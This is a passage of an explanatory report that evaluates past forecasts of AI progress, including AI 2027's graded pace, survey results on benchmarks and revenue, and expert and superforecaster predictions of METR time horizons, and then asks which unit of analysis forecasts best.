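This table shows the effect of the unit better than most comparisons between forecasts, because the same people forecast the same milestone. The share of tasks gives an earlier date than people's total output, as the surveys of AI researchers might suggest. But the earliest date comes from the pace of AI progress, which is the broadest measure. One reason is that the AI Futures Model lets automation speed up further progress, while the simple extrapolations of tasks and output do not. The model's date moves later if its runs must also match a speedup of 1.2 in May, which implies slower growth.

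Other forecasters revised their views in the same direction, but by less. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and argues that people should have revised their dates months before they did. In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026) considers the METR report strong evidence that full automation of AI R&D will come sooner, but only moderate evidence that progress would keep accelerating afterwards. All the AI Futures Project's dates assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

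### How *AI 2027* has done

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded the numerical predictions in *AI 2027*, which they co-wrote. They calculated a pace for each prediction, where 1 means that events are on schedule and 0.5 means they are happening half as fast. They found an overall pace of about 0.65. With more data, they raised it to about 0.75 in July, and in August they gave a range of 0.7 to 0.9.

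The result depends a good deal on which measure one looks at:

- *Benchmark tasks.* The scenario had AI solving 85% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of small software repairs, by mid-2025. The best score was 74.5%, barely above the starting point of 72%.
- *Time horizon.* The 80% horizon was moving at 1.04 times the pace of the group's original model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the curve it had published, which contained an error.
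- *Revenue.* OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion by the end of 2025, against a forecast of $18 billion. By September 2026 the leading company was far ahead of schedule, with Anthropic earning about $65 billion a year instead of the predicted $38 billion, according to Todd.
- *Uplift.* This lagged behind the other measures, mainly because the authors decided that AI had helped researchers less in early 2025 than they had thought.

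Uplift is the most relevant of these for forecasting AI research, but its score is little evidence of the forecast's quality because it compares two of the authors' own estimates. After METR's report, they concluded that the speedup from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. AI improved between August and November, but most of that reversal must have come from better information about how much AI was already helping.

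The overall pace also depends partly on how the predictions are combined. In February, averaging over categories of prediction gave a pace of 0.58 to 0.66, while the median of the individual predictions was 0.84. Even so, few other forecasts from early 2025 have come as close to what happened as *AI 2027*, which described the single course of events its authors thought most likely. Their median forecast was later.

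### Forecasts about tasks

Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people predicted where AI would stand at the end of 2025. AI Digest ran the survey and recruited most respondents through X and its own newsletter. The respondents were mostly early in their careers, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. About half of the questions were about benchmarks related to AI R&D.

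| Measure | Starting point | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning engineering) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

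The forecasts for tasks were good, with two nearly exact, two too low and one too high. The revenue forecast was about half the true figure, partly because the survey gave an outdated starting figure, but Epoch AI calculates that tripling the correct one would still have given only $19.2 billion.

People who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast task performance about as accurately as those who expected them later. A forecaster can therefore predict next year's benchmark scores well and still be wrong by decades about when AI research will be automated, because the two groups disagree about what the scores mean. RE-Bench, for example, has seven tidy problems with quick feedback, which is very different from coordinating research across millions of lines of code.

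The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that three of the project's staff came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413 in the same survey. Kokotajlo, who came 41st, did worst on RE-Bench, the benchmark closest to AI research, where he predicted faster progress than happened.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel was much too cautious about tasks. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert in late 2025 expected AI to solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% within weeks of the survey closing. A reader's comment suggests that the set had only 15 problems, so one extra solution would raise the score by almost seven points, but the forecast was far too low even allowing for luck.

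The panel made a similar mistake in the spring. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that experts expected the longest 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 to be 3.4 hours, and superforecasters expected 3.5. METR measured 3.1 hours for Mythos Preview on 8 May, three days before the survey ended.

Cotra, who now works at METR, also underestimated the time horizon despite following it closely. In January 2026 her median forecast for the 50% horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, and she gave a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached roughly 12 hours within weeks, and by the autumn GPT-6 Astra had reached about a working week.

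According to Todd, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most, and experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were the main group to be too optimistic, though only slightly. Things they expected in six months typically took six to eighteen months.

Todd's own forecasts went wrong partly because AI progress had sped up in 2024 and it was unclear whether the faster trend would last. He often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one, but progress continued at the faster pace. He also underrated how quickly scores can climb from a low base. A benchmark score that doubles from 2% to 4% may later double from 10% to 20%, a gain five times as large in percentage points.

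Forecasts about larger units of work have also been far off. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median date for AI solving a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI's AI agents had found a solution to one of them, and OpenAI published it with a computer-checked proof. Such a problem is closer to a whole research project than to a benchmark question, but a proof is much easier to check than most results in AI research.

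### Can this record show which unit forecasts best?

Nearly all the forecasts that have come due are about tasks. The few about jobs include OpenAI's goal of an automated research intern, which the company judged itself. Todd and most other forecasters also correctly expected that AI would not yet have much effect on employment. No forecast date for an Automated Coder, a Superhuman AI Researcher or an AI that builds its successor has passed. The August model's forecast of the research speedup has been tested once, against an estimate that is itself uncertain.

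Differences between forecasters also make it hard to compare units of analysis. People who followed AI Digest were about right on programming and mathematics benchmarks in 2025, while the Forecasting Research Institute's experts were far too low on a programming benchmark for 2026, even though both groups were forecasting tasks. Comparing the institute's task forecasts with the AI Futures Project's speedup forecasts would therefore mostly reflect differences between the forecasters.

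To compare units fairly, the same people would have to forecast several of them for the same date. The AI Futures Project and AI Digest have come close to this with a survey for 2026 that asks about benchmark scores, revenue and uplift. The benchmark forecasts will be easy to score, but scoring the uplift forecasts will require a judgment about what uplift was. METR's uplift range for Anthropic alone, from 1.1 to 2.9, would fit forecasts of both 1.3 and 2.5.
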